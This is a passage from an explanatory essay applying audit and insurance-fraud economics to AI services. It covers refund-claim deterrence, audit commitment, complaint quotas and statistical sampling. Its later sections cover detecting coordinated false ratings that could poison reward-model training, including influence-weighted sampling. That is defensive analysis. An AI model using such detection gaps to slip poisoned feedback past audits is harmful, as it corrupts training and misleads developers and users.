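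A customer with a minor fault gets $20 for the truth and $50 on average for a lie, and so lies. Customers with worse faults get $60 or $100 for the truth, so they have no reason to lie. Das and colleagues prove that people always lie if their honest payment is below $u$ and tell the truth if it is above $u$. This is because a given lie is worth the same to everyone who tells it, while the truth is worth more to higher types. To keep everyone honest, the company has to lower $u$ to just below $20 by auditing slightly more than 25% of $60 claims and slightly more than 40% of $100 claims.

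Auditing enough to deter every lie may not be worth the cost. In Das and colleagues' simulations, when nearly everyone truly belongs to the highest type, the best policy lets everybody claim it, because almost everyone audited would be honest. An auditor who tolerates some lies can still get all the liars to make the same report by checking it slightly less often than the others. Das and colleagues' algorithm searches for the best policy by trying each combination of the lowest type to keep honest and the report to leave to the liars.

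Their example with two types shows how much can depend on a small difference in the audit rate. In dollar terms, a reporter receives $100 for a low report and $200 for a high one, half the reporters are of each type, and a false high report carries a $400 penalty if audited. Each audit costs the auditor $100. Before payment, the auditor values an honest low report at $300, an honest high report at $400 and a false high report at nothing. A low type expects $100 from telling the truth and $200 − $400$p$ from lying, so the two are equal at $p$ = 1/4. The basic threshold gives the same answer, since lying earns $100 more than the truth if it succeeds and $300 less if it is caught.

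| Share of high reports checked | What low types do | Auditor's average net gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Lie | $20 |
| 25% | Either | $25 to $187.50 |
| 26% | Tell the truth | $187 |
| 50% | Tell the truth | $175 |

At a checking rate of exactly 25%, low types are indifferent, and any mixture of truth and lies is an *equilibrium*, a pattern in which nobody could gain by changing their own report. Much earlier work assumed that people would settle on the truth. Das and colleagues assume that they settle on whatever is worst for the auditor, which here leaves it with $25. No rate is exactly optimal under this assumption. The auditor does better as it lowers its rate towards 25%, but loses almost everything at 25% itself. The algorithm instead finds rates whose worst outcome is as close as the auditor likes to the best it could guarantee. In this example, checking one percentage point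 more than necessary costs 50 cents per person, and checking slightly too little costs more than $160. An auditor unsure of its customers' gains should therefore err on the side of checking more.

Das and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an auditor gains nothing from *adaptive* audits, which check more often when suspiciously many large claims come in. Whatever rule the auditor follows, it applies some set of audit rates to the reports it receives, and those reports must be an equilibrium under those rates. Fixed rates could therefore support any pattern of reports that an adaptive rule can produce. The auditor can use an adaptive rule to exclude bad patterns, for example by threatening to check everyone if the reports look wrong, but it can achieve almost the same result by moving its fixed rates slightly off the point of indifference.

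The proof requires that the penalty grow no faster, in proportion, than the payment as claims get larger. It also assumes that the auditor knows how common each true type is and that no single person can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports. The last assumption fails if one person has a thousand accounts, so an AI developer cannot use the theorem to justify ignoring a sudden flood of complaints. Das and colleagues also offer a method for an auditor that does not know the mix of types. It adjusts the rates over many rounds, and its average shortfall against the best fixed rates shrinks towards zero.

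False claims can also protect the people who file them when there are too many to check. If the AI company in the earlier example has 1,000 customers and can make no more than 200 checks, it is an equilibrium for every customer to claim a total failure, however the company allocates the checks. Each claim then has at most a 20% chance of being checked, so a lie is worth at least $100 − 0.2 × $200 = $60, which is as much as a customer with a serious fault would get for telling the truth. All of these results assume that audits never make mistakes, and Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work.

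### When a user says an AI agent failed

For a claim that an AI agent failed, $t$ is usually easy to find, because it is the refund or the unpaid fee, such as the $200 at stake for the client who rejects a good market survey. $B$ is less certain, because closing an account hurts customers only if they can't easily replace it. A business that would lose $1,800 by moving to another supplier has a threshold of 200/2,000, or 10%. For someone who can open a new account with $5 worth of effort, it is 200/205, or about 98%. Many AI services offer free accounts, so $B$ is often close to zero and the developer would have to check nearly every claim. Heavier penalties for repeat offenders don't solve this, since a new account has no history.

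Small fees make checking harder to justify. Salesforce's customer-service agent costs $2 per resolved inquiry, and paying a person to read the conversation and decide whether the agent resolved it might cost $5. To keep the cost of checking down to 10 cents per complaint, the vendor could check only 2% of complaints, and would then need a $98 penalty to deter a lie that saves the customer $2. The vendor could plausibly impose that penalty on a business with a long contract, but hardly on an anonymous user.

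How well a check works also depends on the task. If an agent was supposed to move a database, an engineer can compare the two copies, and $d$ is close to 1. When the task was to calm an angry customer, the auditor may have little more than the conversation and the client's opinion of it. A client who stands to gain $200 from a false claim and lose $200 if caught has a threshold of one half, so if the check exposes fewer than half of false claims, even checking every claim won't deter this client.

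False ratings are even harder to deter. A developer that catches one can delete it, but a rater with a free account then loses only the influence they hoped to gain. With $B$ at zero, the threshold is 1 whether the rater hoped to gain $20 or $20,000, and no developer can check every rating. Limiting how far one account can move the model reduces $t$, but this doesn't lower the threshold while $B$ and $m$ are both zero. It helps once $t$ falls below the effort and discomfort of lying. Someone who would need $5 to go to that trouble won't do it for $4 worth of influence, even if nobody checks.

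## When the auditor cannot bind itself or cannot fine

The audit rates in the previous section work only if the auditor keeps checking after people have stopped lying, and only if a liar has something to lose. Both conditions may fail for an AI developer.

### Why some false claims remain

Suppose an AI service refunds $100 whenever a customer reports a failed job, and spends $20 on each claim it checks. A customer caught lying loses the refund and an account worth $100, so by the deterrence formula, checking half the claims is enough. But once everyone is honest, each check costs $20 and saves nothing, so the service stops checking. Customers then start to lie, and checking saves money again.

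The two sides settle where neither gains by changing. If a share $\mu$ of claims is false, a check costs $c$ and saves $\mu t$ on average, where $t$ is the refund. The service would check every claim if $\mu t$ were above $c$, and none if it were below. It is willing to check only some of them when

$$\mu = \frac{c}{t}$$

which here is 20/100, or 20%. Customers, for their part, are willing to lie only some of the time when the service checks exactly half the claims. In equilibrium, then, a fifth of claims are false and the service checks half of all claims. Schiller (2003) gives the same formula for insurers in *The Impact of Insurance Fraud Detection Systems*.

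If 800 customers have had real failures, another 200 will file false claims. The service makes 500 checks for $10,000, catches 100 of the false claims and pays the remaining 900 claims, for a total of $100,000. If it could bind itself to checking half the claims, even when it expected to find no false ones, nobody would file a false claim. It would then pay $80,000 in refunds and $8,000 for 400 checks, which is $12,000 less in total.

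Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) worked out this kind of equilibrium for the US Internal Revenue Service in *The Tax Compliance Game*. In earlier models, the agency announced its audit policy before taxpayers filed their returns. Graetz and colleagues objected that the agency would want to depart from the policy once it had the returns, and that taxpayers would foresee this and ignore the announcement. In their model, the agency decides which returns to audit only after it has seen them.

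The tax agency also keeps the fines, so the false share in that model is the audit cost divided by the recovered tax plus the fine. If the AI service could collect a $100 fine instead of closing the account, each lie it caught would be worth $200 and the false share would fall to 10%. Closing an account hurts the customer just as much but earns the service nothing. A harsher ban therefore means the service has to make fewer checks, but the false share stays at 20%.

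In this model, more expensive audits lead to more fraud but don't change the chance that a claim is checked. At $40 a check, the false share rises to 40% and the service still checks half the claims. If more people are willing to lie, the total amount of fraud stays the same because each of them lies less often, but this holds only while there are enough of them. If only 100 of the service's customers would ever lie, at most 100 claims in 900 are false, or 11%, and a check isn't worth its $20 cost. All 100 then lie and the service pays them. Checking is also not worthwhile for a vendor that earns $2 per inquiry and must spend $5 to read the conversation, however many of its customers lie.

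For a developer that trains on these reports, keeping a false claim out of the data might be worth $300 on top of the refund. The false share then falls to 20/400, or 5%. The $300 affects how much the developer checks only if the developer knows that figure, or at least believes it.

Raising the refund would have a similar effect, since $c/t$ falls as $t$ rises. Schiller shows that insurers who can't commit should pay more than the true loss, because the larger payout gives them a stronger reason to audit. *Models of insurance fraud*, a dissertation, reaches the same conclusion. An AI service that paid $200 for a failed $100 job would halve its share of false claims, but few finance departments would agree to this, because the service would also pay double on every honest claim and have to check two-thirds of claims instead of half.

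*Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (Picard, 1996) models insurers who compete on price and can't tell honest policyholders from opportunists. If the insurers can't commit to an audit policy, honest policyholders are worse off, and their loss can be large enough to shut down the market. The counterpart for AI services would be vendors that stop offering refunds on the customer's word.

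### Ways to keep the audits going

Picard's remedy is a common agency that insurers fund in advance to pay some or all of their audit costs. If such an agency paid $15 of the $20 cost of each check, the AI service would find checking worthwhile once 5% of claims were false, so the share of false claims would settle at that level. Several AI developers could fund an agency like this to examine disputed jobs, though it would have to read their customers' conversations.

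Getting companies to join is harder. Schiller points out that where insurers compete freely on price, they can't recover what they paid in, because the money is already spent when they set their premiums. Boccard and Legros (2002) find in *Audit Competition in Insurance Oligopolies* that insurers gain from a joint audit agency only when competition is moderate.

An auditor could instead hire an outside firm under a contract that rewards it for checking the promised share. Melumad and Mookherjee proposed this in 1989, and Schiller gives two reasons to doubt it. Once the claims are in, the auditor and the firm can both gain by rewriting the contract to skip the checks and split the savings. The firm may also check carelessly, since the auditor can't easily tell. An AI developer could reduce the first risk by promising its customers not to change the contract.

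If a developer published its audit rate and had an accountant confirm it, stopping the audits would be embarrassing. Publishing would also help the developer build a reputation for checking, since new customers need to see what it did in earlier years. Yet Lang and Wambach (2008) observe in *The fog of fraud* that few insurers publish their rates, and they think the secrecy may be deliberate. Secrecy can deter lying because many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. Suppose a customer guesses that the service checks 40% of claims but puts a weight of one-fifth on the possibility that it checks all of them. The customer then acts as if the rate were 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100%, or 52%, and doesn't lie, although a published rate of 40% would have been too low to deter anyone. An insurance executive told Lang and Wambach that publishing such details might encourage more people to attempt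 fraud.

The argument for keeping the audit rate secret assumes that customers who don't know the rate will fear it is high. People who click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply probably don't imagine that anyone will investigate, so secrecy is unlikely to deter them. A developer could reasonably publish the rate for refund claims, where customers may underestimate it, and keep secret how it picks which claims to audit.

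The simplest device is a budget that the audit team must spend no matter what it finds. For the same reason, nobody should judge an anti-fraud unit by the money it recovers. The budget has to grow with the number of claims. Suppose the AI service receives 800 honest claims and sets aside money to check 400. If another 2,000 customers whose jobs went well also file claims, each claim has only a one-in-seven chance of a check, and customers gain by lying. Graetz and colleagues call this effect congestion. They found that in their simple model an agency with too small a budget typically faces lies from everyone willing to lie, although the effect is less drastic when people can choose how much to misreport. A developer would do better to reserve enough money to check a fixed share of claims. It could write the same rule into its training procedure, so that no training run starts until staff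 have examined a set share of the new reports.

### One engineering fix and no fines

Commitment is of little use to an auditor that has no penalty to threaten. A developer will rarely sue a customer over an exaggerated bug report, but it can withhold something the customer wants.

In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study the case where the auditor can commit to a rule in advance but cannot fine. Someone has one good to give away, and several people want it. Each knows how much value the giver would get from choosing them, but the giver can learn this only by paying for a check. No money passes between the giver and these people, so the worst a liar risks is going without the good.

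For example, an AI company has one engineering team free, and a bank, a hospital and a retailer each want it to fix a failure in the company's system. Each fix is worth between $0 and $100,000 to the AI company, with every value equally likely, and worse failures are worth more to fix. Only the customer knows how bad its failure was, and finding out costs the company $8,000 in staff time.

If the company helped whoever reported the worst failure, all three customers would report a disaster. It could check the top report every time and refuse the customer if the report was false. That keeps everyone honest, but it wastes money when the top report is below $8,000, because the check then costs more than the fix is worth. The company can then skip the check and give the team to one customer chosen in advance, such as the bank.

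The company can now check the bank less often as well. If the hospital and the retailer both report small failures, the bank gets the team whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie and the company doesn't need to check it. If either of the others reports a large failure, the bank can get the team only by making the top report, which the company will check. The bank is what Ben-Porath and colleagues call the favored agent.

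The company still has to decide how large a rival's failure must be before it looks into the matter. Giving the bank the team without a check is worth $50,000 on average. Write $t_1$ for the true value of fixing the bank's problem and $v$ for the best rival's value after subtracting the cost of a check. Asking the bank for a report and checking the winner is then worth the average of whichever is larger, $t_1$ − $8,000 or $v$. The two options are equal when $v$ is $32,000, which corresponds to a reported value of $40,000. In general, Ben-Porath and colleagues define a cutoff $t_i^*$ for each agent $i$ by

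$$E(t_i) = E(\max\{t_i,\, t_i^*\}) - c_i$$

and set the threshold at $t_i^* - c_i$ for the favored agent. Here $E$ means the average, $t_i$ is the value of giving the good to that agent and $c_i$ is the cost of checking them.

If both the hospital and the retailer report less than $40,000, the company gives the team to the bank without checking the bank's report. Otherwise, it checks the highest of the three reports and helps that customer if the report is true. A retailer with a $10,000 failure gains nothing by claiming $90,000, because the company would check the claim and turn the retailer away.

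| Cost of a check | Report a rival needs | How often the company checks | Average net value if it always checks the top report | Average net value under the favored-agent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $40,000 | 84% | $67,000 | $67,640 |
| $32,000 | $80,000 | 36% | $43,000 | $53,240 |

When checks are cheap, the rule barely improves on checking every time. When they are expensive, it clearly beats both checking every time and giving the bank the team without asking anybody, which yields $50,000. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule does better on average, however many rounds of talking and checking it allows. Every optimal rule amounts to a favored-agent rule or a random choice among equally good favored-agent rules.

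The best customer to favor is the one with the highest $t_i^* - c_i$. Other things equal, a customer is a better choice if it is more expensive to check, its problems tend to be more serious, or its reports leave less uncertainty. The favored customer may still rarely win, and in one of the paper's examples the favored agent gets the good only slightly more than 1% of the time. But it is always at least as well off as it would be if someone else were favored, so customers have a reason to make themselves more expensive to check. A bank could do this by encrypting its logs or delaying access to them. The model doesn't cover this because it takes checking costs as given.

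The model also assumes that a check always reveals the truth. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study people reporting their own performance and find that truthful reports are much harder to get when checks are noisy. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) considers a prize whose winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim, and proposes a different procedure for a large number of rivals. Everyone above a threshold goes on a shortlist, along with a fraction of those below it, and the winner is drawn at random from the list. Including some people with weak claims gives them a chance of winning honestly, and so less reason to exaggerate.

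### Charging more after a complaint

Car insurers often raise a driver's premium after any claim, even if no one has checked it, a practice called *experience rating* or bonus-malus. Moreno, Vázquez and Watt (2006), in *Can Bonus‐Malus Allieviate Insurance Fraud?*, model an insurer that has no other way to deter fraud. They show that, in their simplified setting, some contract of this kind eliminates all fraud without losing the insurer money or driving customers away, if policyholders renew.

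An AI service could copy insurers, who raise premiums after a claim, by adding $10 a month to a customer's bill for a year after each $100 refund. A customer who made a false claim would then receive $100 and pay $120, but so would a customer who made a true one. In insurance, the higher premium can deter false claims without deterring true ones, because a driver whose car is wrecked may need money badly enough to accept it, while a driver with an intact car does not. But a business that has lost $100 on a failed job is hardly poorer than one whose job succeeded, so a surcharge that stops the false claims will stop most of the true ones too. The service would save on refunds but would no longer hear about most of its failures.

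Customers can also avoid the surcharge by switching providers, opening a new account or manipulating their claims. *Collusion Between Retailers and Customers* (2026) reports statistical evidence from Taiwan that policyholders manipulate claims to get around bonus-malus pricing and pay less in deductibles. In the laboratory experiment in *Contract design and insurance fraud*, participants with a deductible filed more false claims than those with full cover, perhaps because they resented the deductible as unfair.

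### Quotas on complaints

A quota limits how often a reporter may give each answer. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) show in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that quotas can keep people honest without audits or payments if they report on many similar matters.

In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, two people repeatedly choose between two options. Each feels strongly about half of the decisions and mildly about the rest. Without a limit, both would claim strong feelings every time, so the rule requires each person to claim them in exactly half of the decisions. Claiming strong feelings in a mild case uses up a claim that would help more in a strong one, so people do best by being as truthful as the quota allows. As the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach those that full honesty would produce. Jackson and Sonnenschein credit Townsend with an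 early version from 1982, in which an insured person may report a low income only a limited number of times.

A customer might give an AI agent 100 jobs a month, of which 10% fail on average, and the vendor might allow ten complaints a month. If each complaint brings a $2 refund, the customer gets $20 whichever jobs it names, so it has no reason to lie but also no reason to take care. If the vendor instead has a person redo the job, the customer wants to use its complaints on jobs that really failed, so its reports are informative.

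The quota hurts an honest customer that has bad luck. Assume that jobs fail independently. More than ten of the 100 will then fail in about four months out of ten, and 16 or more will fail in about one month in 25. A customer with 16 failures has to leave six of them unreported. A strict quota, which demands exactly ten complaints, also harms the truth in lucky months, because a customer with four failures has to invent six. Customers with few jobs suffer most:

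| Jobs a month | Complaints allowed | Average share of real failures above the quota |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 100 | 10 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

Having more jobs doesn't help a customer whose work is unusually hard. If 15% of its jobs fail and the quota assumes 10%, at least a third of its failures go unreported. The vendor could set a higher quota for such customers, but then every customer would say its work is hard.

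Failures of an AI system are often correlated, too. A bad update can break the same kind of job for every customer at once. Under a strict quota, the vendor receives ten complaints from each customer before the update and ten after it. Even with a simple cap, the count stops rising just when it would be most useful. Complaints can still show which jobs went wrong, but the vendor needs another way to measure how many did, such as checking a random sample itself.

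Under Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme, customers would also see all their jobs before choosing which to complain about. In practice, complaints arise one at a time, and a customer that has used its quota by the tenth of the month can't report a disaster on the eleventh. Guo and Horner study decisions made in sequence and note that, without payments, the only way to elicit the truth is to make future decisions depend on present ones. A vendor might therefore give each customer a balance of complaints that refills slowly and carries over from quiet months. Quotas are less effective against people who want to influence the model, since a company allowed ten thumbs-down a month can use all ten on answers that praise its rival, or open more accounts to get more.

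### Signing first

Asking people to promise honesty takes almost no effort, and for several years there seemed to be a proven way to do it. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino and two colleagues reported that people were more truthful if they signed an honesty declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In one of their experiments, conducted in the field with a car insurer, customers who signed first appeared to report about 10% more miles driven, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

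In 2020 the original researchers, with two others, reported repeating one of their laboratory experiments with 1,235 participants and finding that signing the declaration first had no effect. The following year outside researchers showed that the data from the car insurer were fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. An AI developer therefore has no good evidence that moving a declaration to the top of its complaint form would make the complaints more truthful.

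## How many reports to check: audit sampling

Whether auditing is worthwhile depends partly on how many reports are false. An auditor usually has to guess that number at first, but can estimate it by checking a random sample. Auditors also sample to find at least one false report if a batch contains any. A thousand checks usually give a good estimate of the share of reports that are false, but finding a rare false report can take tens of thousands.

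### Estimating the share of false reports

Suppose an AI service receives 50,000 refund claims in a year, checks 1,000 of them at random and finds 60 false. The estimated false share, $\hat p$, is 6%. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different figure, so statisticians attach a margin of error. With $n$ checks, the standard 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

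Here it runs from 4.5% to 7.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

The total number of claims does not appear in the formula, so checking 1,000 claims would reveal roughly as much about a set of 50 million as about a set of 50,000. Auditors of US public companies rely on the same fact. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard, states that the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the population is very small.

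Auditors can project an amount of money in the same way. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements in those 50 items. Dividing $3,000 by the fraction checked gives a projected overstatement of $60,000. The auditor then compares the projection with the largest error the accounts could contain without misleading anyone, and allows for the chance that the sample contained less than its share of the error.

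The interval formula fails when a sample contains no false reports, because it gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor had proved that there were none. A better method is to ask how large the false share $q$ could be before a clean sample became very unlikely. The chance that $n$ random checks all miss is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean checks, the service can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of claims are false.

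A PCAOB example fits this rule. An auditor who can tolerate departures from a company's procedures in 5% of items, and who finds none in a sample of 60, may accept the risk that the true rate is above 5%. Two departures may be too many, even though they are only 3.3% of the sample. If the true rate were 5%, about 42% of such samples would contain two or fewer departures, so finding two is weak evidence that the rate is lower.

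A sample can reveal only what is in the list the auditor draws from. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can't find items missing from the accounts by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, a sample of complaints can show how many complaints are false, but not how many failures went unreported. To learn that, the AI service has to sample from all its jobs.

### Stratified sampling

An auditor can often get a better estimate from the same number of checks by dividing the reports into groups, called *strata*, and sampling each group separately. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 refund claims come from established customers and 1% of these are false, while the other 1,000 come from new accounts and 30% of these are false. The overall false share is 3.9%. A plain random sample of 1,000 claims would estimate that share with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the auditor instead checks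 660 claims from established customers and 340 from new accounts, the margin falls to about 0.84 points. With a plain sample, the auditor would need about 2,000 checks to get the same margin.

The service must then weight each group's result by the group's share of all claims. It would find about 109 false claims in its 1,000 checks, mostly from the new accounts, so an analyst who forgot the weights would report that 11% of all claims were false.

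Stratification also helps with very large items. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors examine every item where they can't accept the risk of missing an error, and sample from the rest. An AI service might check every refund claim above $10,000 and a few percent of the others.

### The Medicare measurement

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, uses stratified sampling to estimate how much it pays out improperly. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals, doctors and suppliers for each service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, draws a sample of claims, and reviewers check them against medical records.

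For the 2025 measurement, CMS sampled 49,061 claims that providers had submitted between July 2023 and June 2024. It based its estimate on 37,651 of them, according to HHS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025), because it excludes some claims, such as those it returned to the provider. CMS estimated that 6.55% of the money, or $28.8 billion of $439.9 billion, was paid improperly, with a 95% interval from 5.9% to 7.2%. The estimate a year earlier was 7.66%, according to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026).

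The simple formula would give a margin of 0.25 points for 37,651 claims, but Medicare's is about 0.65. One likely reason is that Medicare estimates a share of dollars, which a few expensive claims can change a lot. CMS also deliberately reviews a disproportionate number of some kinds of claim. Medical equipment and supplies account for 2% of the money but 23% of the claims reviewed, and CMS estimates that 24% of the money spent on them was improper. It also divides some categories by payment size and by a score for each provider, so that it reviews more claims from providers who are more likely to bill improperly. As in the refund example, it corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting the results.

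A sample that is large enough for the whole country can be too small to be useful for one part of it. In California, 4,542 reviewed claims gave an improper rate of 7.8%, with an interval from 6.4% to 9.1%. In Wyoming, 76 claims gave a rate of 18.5%, with an interval from −7.0% to 44.1%. The rate can't be negative, so the lower limit is a sign that the standard method is unreliable with so few claims. An AI company that wanted to know which of its business customers file false claims would need a large enough sample from each one.

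### Why "improper" does not mean "fraudulent"

An improper payment is one that did not meet Medicare's rules, or that reviewers could not confirm did. Insufficient documentation accounts for 53% of the dollar value of improper payments in the HHS data, and missing documentation for another 12%. A payment for the right treatment would be counted here if the doctor had lost the notes. Treatments that reviewers judged medically unnecessary make up 15%, and billing under the wrong code makes up 11%. The total includes about $1 billion in underpayments.

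CMS therefore warns that its measurement "is not a measure of fraud", and MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, makes the same point. In another program that CMS measures, the tax credits that help people buy health insurance, about 43% of the improper payments went to the right recipient in the right amount but counted as improper because the process broke a rule.

The measurement can also miss fraud, because a provider who forges a complete set of records may pass the review. HHS cautions that payments it counts as correct may include fraud that reviewers did not notice. Fraud that the government stops in time doesn't raise the rate either. For 73 of the sampled claims for urological supplies, such as catheters, the supplier never answered the request for records. Many of these claims were under a payment suspension for Operation Gold Rush, a federal fraud investigation,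 so they counted as errors of zero dollars.

Medicare therefore needs a separate way to judge its exposure to fraud. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Medicare* that the process CMS uses for this does not assess how likely each fraud risk is or how much damage it could do.

An AI developer that samples refund claims won't be able to check all of them, because logs go missing and customers misremember. The PCAOB tells auditors who are testing a company's procedures to treat an item they can't check as a departure from the procedure. That rule is cautious in an audit of procedures, but it is a poor way to judge customers. Suppose the developer samples 1,000 claims, shows that 20 are false and can't decide about another 50. The false share of the sample is then between 2% and 7%. Reporting 7% as the fraud rate would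 accuse up to 50 customers of lying because of gaps in the records. The developer would also need to separate lies from honest mistakes among the 20 false claims.

### Finding at least one false report

For training data, the more urgent question is often whether a log contains a coordinated campaign at all. The chance that $n$ random checks miss every false report is again $(1-q)^n$. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs

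$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If 1% of reports are false, this comes to 299 checks. If 0.01% are false, it comes to 29,956.

Accountants can usually ignore the size of the population because they care about errors as a share of the total. With ratings, the number of false ones may matter more than their share, as it did in the MIT experiment described earlier, where 100 false ratings were enough to change a small model's answers. If 100 coordinated ratings can do harm in a log of any size, the share that the auditor has to detect shrinks as the log grows. The table assumes that each check costs $5 and that the auditor recognizes every false rating they check.

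| Ratings in the log | Share that 100 false ratings make up | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost | Chance that 299 checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 299 | $1,495 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 | $149,780 | 3% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | about $15 million | 0.03% |

The auditor has to check about 3% of the log in each case. The exact numbers are slightly lower because the formula allows the same rating to be checked twice, which an auditor would not do.

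Checks sometimes miss false reports. If a check exposes a false report with probability $d$, the auditor replaces $q$ with $dq$ in the formula. With $d$ at 50%, finding at least one of 100 false ratings among 10,000 takes 598 checks, and with $d$ at 5% it takes about 6,000. The PCAOB calls the risk of such misses nonsampling risk and points out that an auditor can examine every item and still miss an error. (An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026.) The problem is likely to be severe for thumbs-up ratings, because a dishonest thumbs-up for a reply about an obscure company may look just like a sincere one.

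Finding one false rating does not identify the others. A sample of 3% of the log will contain, on average, three of the 100 false ratings, and deleting those three leaves 97 in the training data. To remove 95 of them by random checking alone, the auditor would have to check about 95% of the log. The auditor therefore has to treat the first discovery as a lead and look for ratings that share its account, wording, subject or timing. The PCAOB similarly expects auditors to consider wider implications when they discover fraud than when they discover a mistake. If the developer has already removed user IDs from the ratings, the auditor can compare only their content and timing.

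### Sampling by value

When reports concern money, an auditor can focus on the largest items by choosing each with a probability proportional to its value. Auditors commonly call this *monetary-unit sampling*, and the PCAOB standard lists it among the accepted forms of random selection.

To choose which refund claims to check, the service can treat a batch as one long row of dollars, claim after claim. If the claims total $100,000 and the service can make 50 checks, it picks a random starting point within the first $2,000, takes every 2,000th dollar from there, and checks the claim each chosen dollar belongs to. A $20 claim has a 1% chance of being checked, a $500 claim has a 25% chance, and a claim of $2,000 or more is certain to be checked.

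To estimate the total overpayment, the service multiplies the false fraction of each checked claim by $2,000 and adds up the results. If a $500 claim should have been for $400, a fifth of it was false, so it adds $400 to the estimate. The claim had only a one-in-four chance of being selected, so on average it adds $100, which is the actual overstatement. For claims of $2,000 or more, which the service always checks, it adds the actual overstatement. If all 50 checks find no overstatement, the $3/n$ rule applies to dollars instead of claims, and the service can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the money, or $6,000, was overpaid.

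Under this method, splitting up a false claim only slightly helps the person making it. Someone who replaces one false $2,000 claim with a hundred false $20 claims still faces one check on average, though a check is no longer certain. The method is weaker against understatement, because an item recorded at a tenth of its true value is only a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be.

### Sampling by influence

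A rating has no dollar value, but some ratings change a model far more than others. The counterpart of monetary-unit sampling is to check each report with a probability proportional to its estimated influence on the model. If report $i$ has estimated influence $w_i$ and the developer can make $n$ checks, the probability is

$$\pi_i = \frac{n\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with a maximum of 1.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how widely the influence of a single rating can vary. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer the first of two replies about an obscure investment fund. The fitted gap between the scores is ln(7/3), or 0.85. If one of the seven switches sides, the gap falls to 0.41. If 7,000 of 10,000 raters prefer one of two replies about a popular subject, a single switch moves the gap by less than 0.0005. The rating on the fund therefore has over 900 times as much influence. The difference will usually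 be smaller in practice, because a reward model also learns from ratings on related subjects.

Checking influential reports more often could make a campaign much easier to find. Suppose the log of a million ratings contains 100 false ones, each with 100 times the influence of an ordinary rating. The false ratings then carry about 1% of the total influence, so about 300 influence-weighted checks give a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 29,956 uniform checks. This estimate is optimistic because honest ratings of replies on obscure subjects can be influential too. If 50,000 honest ratings are just as influential, the developer needs about 1,800 checks, still far fewer than with uniform sampling.

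The developer knows part of a report's influence exactly, because it decides how heavily to weight or oversample each kind of report. It can also count the other ratings of the same subject. Measuring the full effect directly means training the model with and without the report and comparing the results, which would take a million extra training runs for a million ratings.

*Influence functions* estimate the same effect from a single trained model. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the reward model's score for a reply that recommends the fund. Removing report $z$ changes it by approximately

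$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ measures how strongly the report pushed the model's parameters to change during training, and $\nabla f$ measures how much the score depends on each parameter. The matrix $H$ describes how tightly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. A report has a large influence if it pushed strongly on parameters that matter for the score and that little other data constrains.

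Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward models to detect labels biased towards long or flattering replies. They needed a small set of trusted comparisons to show which bias to look for. The method is therefore better suited to testing a specific suspicion, such as a campaign about one fund, than to searching for a campaign on an unknown subject.

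The formula for influence estimates also assumes that removing a report changes the model only slightly, which may not hold when 100 coordinated reports are removed together. An estimate for the reward model covers only part of the training process, because the developer then uses that model to train another one. Influence estimates are therefore a reasonable guide to which reports to check first, but they can't establish that the unchecked ones are harmless.

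The developer can soundly estimate the share of false reports using only rough estimates of influence, as long as it records each report's probability of selection, $\pi_i$, and never sets it to zero. It can then count each false report it finds as $1/\pi_i$ reports, so misjudging influence makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. For instance, the developer could choose half its checks uniformly at random and weight the other half by estimated influence, so that a false rating with a badly underestimated influence could still be checked.

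## Which reports to check: suspicion scores and false accusations

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how many reports are false, but an inefficient way to find the false ones. Insurers instead look for warning signs, such as a duplicated bill or a claimant who is reluctant to provide original documents. They combine these signs into a *suspicion score*, which rises with the probability that a claim is false, and investigate the claims that score highest. Dionne and colleagues worked out how to build such a score and where to set the cut-off for investigation. Insurers that use this method find false claims far more cheaply than by checking at random, but they also investigate many honest people.

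### From warning signs to a cut-off

Each sign is either on or off, so two signs can form four patterns and 13 signs can form 8,192. For each pattern $i$, the insurer estimates how often it occurs among false claims, $p_i^f$, and among true ones, $p_i^n$. It then ranks the patterns by the ratio $p_i^f/p_i^n$. If a share $z$ of all claims is false, the probability that a claim with pattern $i$ is false is

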